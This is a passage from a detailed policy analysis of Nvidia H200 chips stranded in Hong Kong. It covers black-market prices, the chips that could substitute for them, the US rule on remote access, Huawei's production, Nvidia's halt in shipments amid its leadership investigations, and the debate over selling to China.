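| Around December 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | TechNews, from the Financial Times |
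| April 2026 | Nearly $1 million | Ifeng |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | Ifeng |
| Late October 2026 | More than 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) | AsiaOne, from Reuters |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 方, from the South China Morning Post |

The earliest price comes from chip traders interviewed by the Financial Times, whose article TechNews summarised in *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). In June the same server cost about $400,000 in the United States, according to Ifeng's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), so Chinese buyers were paying a little under three times the American price. By late November they were paying five to six times as much, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

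A crackdown on smuggling explains part of this widening gap, because it pushed up prices even for hardware several generations old. Servers with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, tripled in price to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Some buyers turned to gaming cards instead. 方 wrote that by December resellers in Shenzhen had run out of B300 servers, and customers who needed servers immediately had to take an H200, H100 or A100.

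Smuggling has nevertheless brought a great deal of hardware into China over the years. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. An H200 draws up to 1,275 watts with its share of the server, so that much power would run nearly 1.2 million of them, about twice the stock in Hong Kong. The equivalent number of H200s could be lower if the estimate includes cooling or many older chips, and higher if it includes many Blackwells. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but its upper bound is 1.6 million, so both estimates could be right.

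These chips are already in use, however, so they do not help a company that needs more. A buyer trying to add 10,000 H200s at the October asking price would pay about $1.1 billion, compared with $270 million for licensed chips, and might wait a long time for brokers to find 1,250 servers. Large training runs need many matching servers delivered together, but smugglers supply whatever they can get. Nvidia also refuses to service or support B300 systems that it finds in restricted countries, according to Ifeng. A company can replace a few failed chips from its own spares, but keeping up with failures would be much harder with thousands of chips running for months.

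### Weaker cards that Nvidia can sell legally

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, according to two people cited in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The RTX Pro 5500 is a graphics card for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and film studios use. At about $11,400 each, the cards would cost more than $35 billion, over twice the estimated value of the H200s in Hong Kong. Two of the article's sources put total orders from China at more than six million.

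The card's main attraction is its memory. It has 84 gigabytes, and as many processing cores as Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). One card can hold the largest Llama 2 model, which takes up 70 gigabytes. Two cards cost about $4,000 less than one licensed H200 and have 168 gigabytes between them, compared with the H200's 141.

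The RTX Pro 5500 has slower memory than the H200. It uses GDDR7, an ordinary graphics memory, while the H200 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers next to the processor. On the RTX 5090, GDDR7 delivers about 1.8 terabytes per second, a little over a third of the H200's 4.8. At that speed, the RTX Pro 5500 could generate at most about 26 tokens per second for one user of Llama 2, compared with 68 for the H200. Even 26 tokens per second is faster than most people read, so the card is adequate for a chatbot. It should also work well for generating images and adapting small models.

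Training a large model on such cards is much harder because they exchange data slowly. Nvidia's current workstation cards lack the fast direct links that connect the H200s in a server, so they communicate through the server's standard expansion slots at about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, a seventh of the H200's speed. The cards have to combine their results after every training step, and most of them would spend much of their time waiting. The slower connection matters little for inference if the whole model fits on one card.

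US export rules also limit the card's arithmetic speed, because they begin to control chips of this kind at a processing score of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's 15,800. Three million RTX Pro 5500s would therefore have the arithmetic speed of at most about 910,000 H200s. On paper, the order from the three companies could more than replace the stock of 600,000 H200s, at least for inference.

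Nvidia cannot make six million cards. One of Reuters' sources said the company had told its partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested. Another said Nvidia could produce no more than three million of the cards in 2027 to supply customers worldwide. Two weeks later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies would get only "some tens of thousands" over the next few months, roughly 1 per cent of their orders. One per cent would be 60,000 cards, equal to at most 18,000 H200s. If Nvidia eventually delivered 10 per cent, the cards would equal at most about 180,000 H200s.

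The orders also probably overstate what the companies want. A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs, and no report says anyone has paid in advance. Chinese companies' orders for two million H200s at the end of 2025 were similarly large and led to few sales.

Beijing may have several reasons to treat the cards differently from the H200. The cards do not have to pass through an American laboratory on their way to China, which removes one opportunity for tampering. They are also useful for design and film work, so a ban would affect companies outside AI. And because they are poor at large-scale training, they are less likely to make Chinese AI developers dependent on Nvidia for their most important work.

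A government mainly interested in protecting domestic chipmakers might reach the opposite conclusion. RTX cards are best at inference, the market that Beijing's July terms reserved for Chinese processors. There is also a precedent for a block. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies to stop buying an earlier card of the same type, the RTX Pro 6000D. The new orders suggest that the companies expect better treatment this time, but whether they will get it won't be clear until the cards arrive in large numbers.

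### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. It signs a contract with a data centre operator in a country such as Malaysia to rent a set number of chips for a set period. Its engineers upload their data and code, start the training run over the internet, and download the finished weights. Distance has little effect on training speed, because almost all communication is between chips inside the data centre.

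Renting computing power remotely was legal under US rules for years. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that Chinese-owned companies needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, which left renting from a foreign owner as the main legal way to use them abroad.

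The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 19 November. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence before supplying such chips to any data centre, "wherever located", that they know will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

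The rule's threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 758 H200s, or 95 servers, would reach it. With slightly fewer chips, again assuming 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 53 years. A company could not avoid the threshold by splitting a run across connected sites, because BIS adds up the chips in data centres that share work over a network. The company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be useful for inference but not for a single large training run.

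The rule controls the supply and transfer of chips according to how the data centre will use them, including when an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. This is narrower than treating remote access itself as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of Nanos and colleagues' article, described the rule. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". They could perhaps keep using the chips they already have, but they would risk being unable to buy more from Nvidia.

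Commercial recommender systems, the software that selects videos and products for users, are exempt. The exemption matters a good deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on such systems, but it doesn't help a company that rents chips to train language models.

BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. The requirement affects smuggling as well as rental, because brokers can no longer rely on an unlicensed first sale to a local company there.

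#### Whether the rule covers Hong Kong

The new rule applies to data centres in Hong Kong, since US export law counts the city as part of China. Its practical effect there is less clear, because exporters already needed a licence to send H200s to the city. The January licensing policy also required buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to its Federal Register text.

If Tencent has a US licence for its own H200s and runs them in Hong Kong, as Beijing reportedly wanted, the new rule probably adds little, because BIS has already approved Tencent as the user. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), supports this reading, since it describes the target as data centres in third countries. But if Tencent wanted to rent its spare chips to another Chinese AI company, it could need a further licence. The rule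 would then make it harder for Chinese companies to share the few H200 servers that Hong Kong has enough electricity to run.

#### The effect on rental so far

Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Companies that sell Nvidia hardware have told neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips, that they will not supply neoclouds that rent to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, citing CNBC. BIS would still allow rentals below the threshold, and larger ones with a licence. But a seller may find it simpler to refuse all such customers than to check how many chips each one rents out and to whom.

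AIAIAI.FYI said SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also relayed reports that Nvidia had told partners to halt server shipments to four South-East Asian countries and that banks had suspended related loans.

In late November, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States, according to 方. At that rate, $12.58 billion would pay for about 200,000 B300s for a year, which have roughly the computing power of 450,000 H200s. The contracts may run for several years and so cover fewer chips, and some of the customers may not be Chinese. Still, the amount suggests that rental abroad was a substitute of about the same order of magnitude as the stock.

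Renting was also expensive. At that hourly rate, a B300 costs about $63,000 a year. A B300 can do about 2.3 times as much 8-bit computation as an H200, so renting the computing power of one H200 for a year costs about as much as buying a licensed one. The rent includes the building, electricity and maintenance, which a buyer has to pay for separately.

The price of renting a B300 in China rose by nearly 10 per cent between mid-November and early December, 方 reported, while the American price fell by 7 per cent from its October level. Two or three weeks of prices are not much evidence, but prices would probably diverge in this way if Chinese customers were losing foreign capacity and looking for replacements at home.

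Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That implies a gap of about six months now. The forecast is the best available indication of how much rental matters to a Chinese AI developer, but it may be pessimistic, because Moonshot would gain from persuading American officials that the controls are too harsh, or Chinese officials that it needs H200s. It also assumes a complete loss of access, which BIS could prevent by granting licences.

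SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models in China and running the finished models abroad. Inference is easier than training to divide into blocks below the threshold, so this would be a sensible use of the remaining foreign capacity. It would also make chips that are good at training and already in China more valuable.

### Domestic chips

Of the four sources, only Chinese chipmakers have output that isn't controlled by Nvidia or foreign data-center owners. Epoch AI expects the largest, Huawei, to produce chips in 2026 with the combined arithmetic speed of about 880,000 H200s. That would take about 1.1 million chips if all of them were Ascend 910Cs, and nearly 1.8 million if all were the slower Ascend 950s, so the actual number is probably in between. Huawei has not published a figure for 2026.

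Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He relied on Huawei's own data, and the company acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. The claim is plausible but doesn't require large Ascend sales, since Nvidia had made few licensed sales to China by the end of July. Huawei would also have difficulty counting smuggled chips.

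Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is the other main supplier. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described the two companies as set to dominate China's AI server market.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, 方 wrote, citing Reuters. But Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. This is partly because Huawei depends on SMIC's less advanced manufacturing process.

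The other limit is memory, because no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in large volumes. Huawei ships its own without naming the supplier, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). Without knowing the supplier, outsiders can't easily judge how many chips Huawei can finish. Chinese designers have already passed rising memory costs on to buyers, raising the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50 per cent in two months, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026).

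Huawei's next training chip will need more of this scarce memory. The Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, has 288 gigabytes of it, with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Both figures are about twice the H200's. Huawei brought the launch forward by three quarters, which suggests it sees an opening while Nvidia's chips are scarce. But each 960DT uses twice as much memory as a 950DT, so if Huawei cannot obtain more HBM, it can make only half as many 960DTs as it could 950DTs.

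#### Training on domestic chips

Chinese companies already run many finished models on domestic chips. The evidence on training is more mixed. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend processors running at about 30 per cent of their peak speed. That is a respectable result for a model of that type, and it shows that large-scale training on Ascend is possible, at least for the company that designed the chips.

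DeepSeek had a worse experience. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend for inference. Both accounts are more than a year old, and Huawei's software may have improved a lot since then.

Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), which suggests that they cannot yet do so. MERICS judged that Chinese chips were neither plentiful nor powerful enough, especially for the large companies building the most general models. Beijing's willingness to allow some H200s for training also suggests that domestic chips do not yet meet every need.

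### How far the substitutes replace the missing H200s

The table converts each source of computing power into an equivalent number of H200s, based on arithmetic speed, or on power use where that is the only figure available. The conversion doesn't account for differences in memory, networking and software, most of which favour the H200.

| Source | Approximate equivalent in H200s | Main weakness |
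|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | Less mature training software; limited by manufacturing and memory |
| Smuggled chips, total over several years | 660,000 to 1.2 million | Already in use; new ones scarce and expensive |
| RTX Pro 5500, next few months | Up to 18,000 | Too slow at exchanging data for large training runs |
| RTX Pro 5500, if Nvidia fills 10 per cent of orders | Up to 180,000 | The same |
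| Rental abroad | No reliable count | Needs a US licence above about 758 H200s |

Together these sources provide far more computing power than the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would, but most of it would exist even if Beijing let those chips in. Huawei already sells all the Ascend chips it can make, so keeping out the H200s does not give Chinese companies any more of them. Nvidia's production limits the number of RTX cards in the same way. A source can replace the missing H200s only if it grows in response to their absence. The unofficial market can grow only at several times the licensed price, and rental abroad, which could have grown fastest, now depends on American licences.

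Chinese companies can therefore replace the H200s reasonably well for inference but poorly for large-scale training. Inference work divides easily, so they can combine domestic chips, RTX cards and small blocks of rented capacity. Training a leading model requires tens of thousands of well-connected chips in one place. A company that wants to do this can wait for more Ascends and have its engineers adapt its software, or use the Nvidia chips it already has and release new models less often. The shortage is likely to be worse in early 2027 than when Reuters reported the stock, because the deadline for foreign data centres falls in February and Huawei's better training chip will have only just started shipping.

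## Why Nvidia stopped shipping, and what can happen to the stock

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She did not say why. Nvidia was facing a leadership crisis and several investigations, but it also had a commercial reason to stop, because Beijing was letting very few H200s into the mainland. The halt matters for chips already in Hong Kong mainly if Nvidia still owns them.

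### What Nvidia announced

Kress made the statement on an earnings call, just after Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China. She said the company had left such products out of its forecast for the following quarter and had no current plans to ship more. According to AsiaOne, she did not say whether the halt was permanent. The article included no comment from Beijing or the Chinese buyers.

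The missing guidance is weak evidence about future sales, because in August Nvidia also told investors to expect nothing from data-centre computing in China and then made its largest licensed sales so far. The new information was that shipments had stopped. Reuters didn't date the last shipment, so Nvidia may have stopped in late October, before the main events of November.

Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair, came closest to explaining why the company stopped shipping. He said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Deccan Chronicle. He could have meant American controls, Chinese controls or both.

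### The leadership crisis and the investigations

The crisis began with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted some of them to China. On 8 November Nvidia's independent directors opened an inquiry into whether Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had broken US law or company policy. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the directors later extended the inquiry to possible breaches of export controls and to Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations.

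Huang left on 12 November. Reuters wrote that he resigned, while Tatlow (2026) wrote in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* that Nvidia fired him. On 17 November, the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export compliance and trade risk. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, days after its chair said it did not intend to, according to Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. In its announcement, Nvidia said that "senior levels of the United States government" had given the board input, and that the inquiry would continue. It also began looking for a chief compliance officer, a new position.

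The allegations about Huang's private life matter here only if they affected where chips went. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave House investigators mixed evidence on that. He said he had called for a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, after Nvidia could not complete a satisfactory inspection in Malaysia, and that Huang did not resist. But investigators also asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the US government about Megaspeed as a favour to the former executive. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary, and Teter's answer is far from confirming the suspicion.

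The interviews also showed that Nvidia had organised its export compliance loosely. Huang told the House committees on 1 December that Teter was the main person in charge. The next day Teter said nobody was, because sales, finance, legal, shipping and other departments shared the work, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). He added that Nvidia had not told the government about its block on Megaspeed and had not automatically told all the companies that build servers with its chips.

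On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*).

Megaspeed's case concerns chips that may have reached China through South-East Asia without a licence. If Reuters' account is right, most of the H200s in Hong Kong came through the licensed trade. None of the investigations is known to concern the Hong Kong chips.

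### The late-filing notice

On 4 December Nvidia notified the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that it could not file its full quarterly report on time. It said it had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Senior managers had failed to disclose relationships as company policy required, and staff had not passed earlier reports about a former executive to the right people. *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 2026) quotes the notice at length.

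Nvidia also withdrew its earlier assurances about these controls for its last annual report and the next two quarterly reports. But it said the weaknesses had not caused any misstatement in past accounts, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Nvidia's published figures for Chinese sales and inventory therefore still stand, though there is less assurance than before that they are accurate. Nvidia said it would file the 10-Q within the five-day extension, which ends on 9 December.

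In the notice, Nvidia wrote that it was rechecking whether "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" had complied with US rules, and whether the answer affected its accounts. According to Second Order by TKN, the notice also listed fines or penalties for any export breach as a risk.

The passage mentions neither the H200 nor a destination. The stock in Hong Kong came from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, but so did most of Nvidia's other products. Taiwanese companies assemble servers for customers around the world, and customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, more than twelve times its licensed sales to China. The review is more likely to concern those servers than the H200s in Hong Kong.

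Taiwan's economics ministry is also considering wider export controls on advanced chips and is working with the United States to investigate illegal transshipment, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*. Depending on how Taiwan writes the rules, future H200s for China could need approval from Taipei as well as Washington and Beijing.

### What could explain the halt

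Nvidia may have stopped because it had nowhere to send more chips. Beijing had not approved large imports, and Nvidia pays a tariff it cannot reclaim on every H200 it sends by the licensed route. Teter said Huang had told Trump that a 25 per cent charge would make the sales unviable. Huang was probably bargaining, since Nvidia went on to sell $2.4 billion worth, but the charge is much harder to justify on chips that a customer may never be able to import. However, Beijing had restricted the H200 since January, so its restrictions alone do not explain why Nvidia stopped straight after its best quarter for licensed sales.

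Huang's departure might explain the timing. *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) cites the interview transcript, in which Teter called Huang Nvidia's "ultimate policymaker" and said Huang had decided in December 2025 to seek the H200 licences, believing that the older chip could help Nvidia compete with Huawei. The halt became public five days after Huang left. But on 2 December, nine days after Huang's return, Teter was still describing the shipments as stopped. If Huang's absence had been the only obstacle, Nvidia might have restarted by then, though nine days is not long.

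Another possibility is that the US government asked Nvidia to stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 22 November that officials had contacted Nvidia's interim management, lead directors and lawyers, and wanted to know who had been aware of possible compliance failures. Nobody has reported that officials asked for a halt in those conversations, or that BIS has withdrawn the H200 licences.

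Teter's testimony suggests that Nvidia had another good reason to pause H200 sales to China. Its directors were looking for export breaches, and it could not check those sales. Asked whether Nvidia had verified all H200 shipments to China, Teter said, "I don't think we have." He knew of no checks inside the country and could not recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections. Nvidia's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, has more than 100,000 chips enrolled, but he said it was not well suited to the Hopper generation.

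Beijing's limits and the investigations probably both contributed to Nvidia's decision to stop shipping. So few chips were getting into the mainland that Nvidia gave up little by stopping, and a compliance failure at that time would have been unusually damaging. This is an inference from the circumstances, and Nvidia has not confirmed any of it.

In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts said US officials were using the controversy around Huang as a pretext for tighter controls they had long wanted. The Communist Party's main newspaper owns the Global Times, so the article is a guide to the official mood, but it is not a government reply and does not show what Beijing will do with the H200s.

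### Whether the halt covers chips already in Hong Kong

Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping "to China". US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so they treat an H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse as already in China. If Kress meant China in that sense, Nvidia has stopped sending new chips, and the halt does not affect the chips already in Hong Kong.

Whether Nvidia can keep a chip in Hong Kong depends on who owns it. If Tencent has bought an H200 and Beijing lets it in, Nvidia cannot stop Tencent from trucking it to Shenzhen. Nvidia could at most refuse to repair the chip or support its software. But if Nvidia still owns the chip, handing it to Tencent would be a new delivery of a licensed Hopper product to a Chinese customer, and Kress said Nvidia had stopped those deliveries. Nvidia probably owns most of the chips, so its decision could keep them in Hong Kong even if Beijing approved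 the imports.

Teter's interview also casts some doubt on how many chips are in Hong Kong. According to Evans, he said that Nvidia had shipped a relatively small number of H200s to China before it stopped. Teter, a lawyer who had helped negotiate the licences, would normally count Hong Kong as China, and 600,000 chips would be more than two thirds of all those BIS had licensed. He may have meant only completed sales, or have been comparing the number with Nvidia's total output. But his description fits better if many of the 600,000 never left Taiwan or the United States, and the halt would certainly cover those chips.

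### Four possible outcomes

The table lists what could happen to an H200 in Hong Kong. The costs are based on the reported price of $27,000 and exclude what the owner has already spent on the chip, except for the tariff.

| Outcome | Who must agree | US licence | Main cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| It enters the mainland | Beijing, and Nvidia if it owns the chip | The existing one, for the buyer it names | About $3,500 in Chinese value-added tax, usually reclaimable |
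| It runs in Hong Kong | The buyer and a data centre, and Nvidia if it owns the chip | The existing one, unless the buyer rents the chip out | About $2,000 a year for electricity, plus space and cooling |
| A buyer elsewhere takes it | The owner, and BIS for some destinations | None for a return to the United States; otherwise depends on the country and buyer | $1,700 to $6,750 of tariff already paid |
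| It stays in storage | Nobody | None | Up to about $5,400 a year in lost value |

#### Beijing approves the imports

Beijing could release chips quickly, because the American side has already licensed, tested and taxed any that arrived lawfully. But Beijing's approvals would have to match the US licences company by company. A company with a quota from Beijing but no American licence could not simply take over chips intended for Tencent.

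Beijing is also unlikely to admit the whole stock at once. The plan reported in July would have allowed at most about 200,000 H200s, and some have already come in. Even if all 200,000 came from Hong Kong, 400,000 would remain there.

The direct cost of importing the chips is modest. China normally charges 13 per cent value-added tax on imports, but businesses can usually deduct it from the tax they collect from customers. Companies would also have to find data centres for the chips, which is easier on the mainland than in Hong Kong.

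#### The chips run in Hong Kong

Beijing has reportedly told companies to use H200s in Hong Kong, so they should not need further permission from the mainland. Electricity to run servers with 10,000 H200s at full power for a year would cost about $20 million, or only 7 per cent of the price of the chips, assuming a rate of 18 US cents per kilowatt-hour. But the city has enough data-centre power for only a small part of the stock.

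A company with more H200s than it needs might want to rent some out, but its US licence limits whom it can serve. Teter sent draft licence terms to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent and passed their proposed changes on to US officials, which gave the buyers some chance to remove conditions they could not meet. When asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply certain customer checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more, he said closer checks on smaller users could lead cloud companies to reject the terms. He could not recall the final threshold. A high threshold would make it easier to share the few H200s running in Hong Kong among many small customers, and harder for BIS to know who those customers were.

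#### Buyers elsewhere take them

Nvidia could bring its own chips back to the United States without an export licence. Chips sent to an American data centre should also be exempt from a second tariff. Selling chips to a third country would require a BIS licence in some cases, especially since the November rule covering five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia. Hong Kong's own licensing system for strategic goods may also apply. A Chinese company reselling its H200s would have to follow the same rules, and the terms of its licence might not allow resale.

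Nvidia has fewer possible customers in Asia than at the start of the year. In July it removed more than half of the Asian companies it had authorised to buy advanced chips, to keep the hardware from reaching China through other countries, according to a report based on three people and relayed in *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026). American and European companies could still take a large number of the H200s, because AI chips are scarce almost everywhere.

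An eight-chip H200 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so air freight at $10 a kilogram would cost only about $160 per chip. The tariff is the larger loss, at $6,750 per chip if customs applied it to the full price, or about $1,700 if customs accepted the estimated production cost instead.

Even so, Nvidia should make money on such a sale. A chip sold elsewhere for $27,000 would leave it at least $13,500 after the highest estimate of the tariff and the estimated $6,750 production cost. It has little reason to leave chips idle for long unless it expects Beijing to relent soon. This makes it harder to believe that Nvidia has let several hundred thousand of its own H200s sit in Hong Kong.

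#### The chips stay and lose value

The chips can stay in Hong Kong without anyone's approval, so they will remain there until the owner, Beijing or Washington acts. Companies often spread the cost of servers over about five years. On that basis, each H200 loses $5,400 in value a year, and all 600,000 together lose $3.2 billion.

In 2026 the loss has been mainly on paper. H200 rental prices more than doubled between January and October, and unofficial prices in mainland China also rose. An owner who kept an H200 in Hong Kong through the year gave up the computing it could have done, but the chip may be worth more now than at the start of the year.

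That is unlikely to last. Nvidia is shipping Rubin, which is two generations newer than the H200, and Huawei's next training chip is due in early 2027. An aging H200 also costs as much to power as a new one, while newer chips do more with the same electricity. Waiting makes most sense for a Chinese company that owns H200s, has nowhere to run them and cannot easily resell them.

### The chip controls in the US defence bill

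Congress is considering new limits on chip exports in the annual defence bill. The bill passes almost every year, so members often attach measures that might not pass alone. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three bills on chip exports. According to Faisal, they would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

A ban in those terms would not cover the H200. BIS does not currently license Blackwell chips for China, so the ban would mainly prevent the administration from starting to do so. If it took effect around the end of 2026, it would last until at least mid-2028. Until then, the H200 would remain among the best Nvidia training chips that a Chinese company could hope to import legally, which would make the chips held in Hong Kong more valuable to their buyers.

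Congress could still adopt something stricter, but the House and the Senate must agree on the same text, and Trump must sign it. At the hearing on the day Scott agreed to add the bills, he said, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him do so. Both statements are in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issued the H200 licences, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

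A ban on new H200 exports would not affect chips already in Hong Kong. To keep those out of the mainland, Congress would have to restrict what licensed buyers may do with chips after delivery, and US officials would need a way to find out where the chips went.

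## The argument over selling H200 chips to China

Supporters of H200 sales argue that they keep Chinese developers working with American technology and take customers from Huawei. Opponents argue that computing power is the main American advantage in AI, and that every chip sold to China reduces it. Most people on both sides made these arguments between December 2025 and April 2026, when they expected China to receive hundreds of thousands of H200s. Beijing has admitted so few that the sales have not yet made Chinese developers dependent on American technology or made China a much stronger rival.

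### The case for selling

Jensen Huang again argued against banning all chip sales to China in written remarks to two House committees on 1 December 2026, quoted in AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He said a ban would push China to build up its own industry and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", though he accepted that national security required some limits. Nvidia also has a lot of money at stake. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025, and *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reported his complaint that the company's share had fallen to zero.

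Huang explained his reasoning most fully in Patel's *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026. Developers write AI software for a particular kind of chip, and many start with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, because so many machines already run it. The more software there is for Nvidia's chips, the more reason the next developer has to choose them. Huang said that half of the world's AI developers were in China, and that Chinese companies released more open models, which anyone can download and run, than companies anywhere else. If those developers worked mainly on Huawei's chips, their models would run best on them, and customers in the Middle East, Africa and South-East Asia who adopted the models would have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

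Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, doubted that selling chips would create lasting dependence. He pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that Tesla and Apple sold well in China but Chinese rivals still overtook them. Huang replied that people can easily change car brands, but moving software to another kind of chip takes a lot of work.

Both were partly right, but Huang's argument applied poorly to the customers approved to buy the chips. BIS licensed sales to about ten large companies, which can best afford engineers to adapt their models to other chips. Smaller developers would find switching harder, but Beijing was steering them towards domestic chips.

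A second argument, made by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is that exports would divert revenue from Chinese chipmakers to American ones and pay for research into better chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) criticised the planned 25 per cent fee for undermining that aim. The fee either makes the H200 more expensive relative to Huawei's chips or leaves Nvidia with less to spend.

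The sums are small for Nvidia. If it sold all 600,000 chips at $27,000 each, it would keep about $8 billion after production costs and the highest estimate of the tariff. That is 7 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to October alone, so Nvidia's research seems unlikely to depend on these sales.

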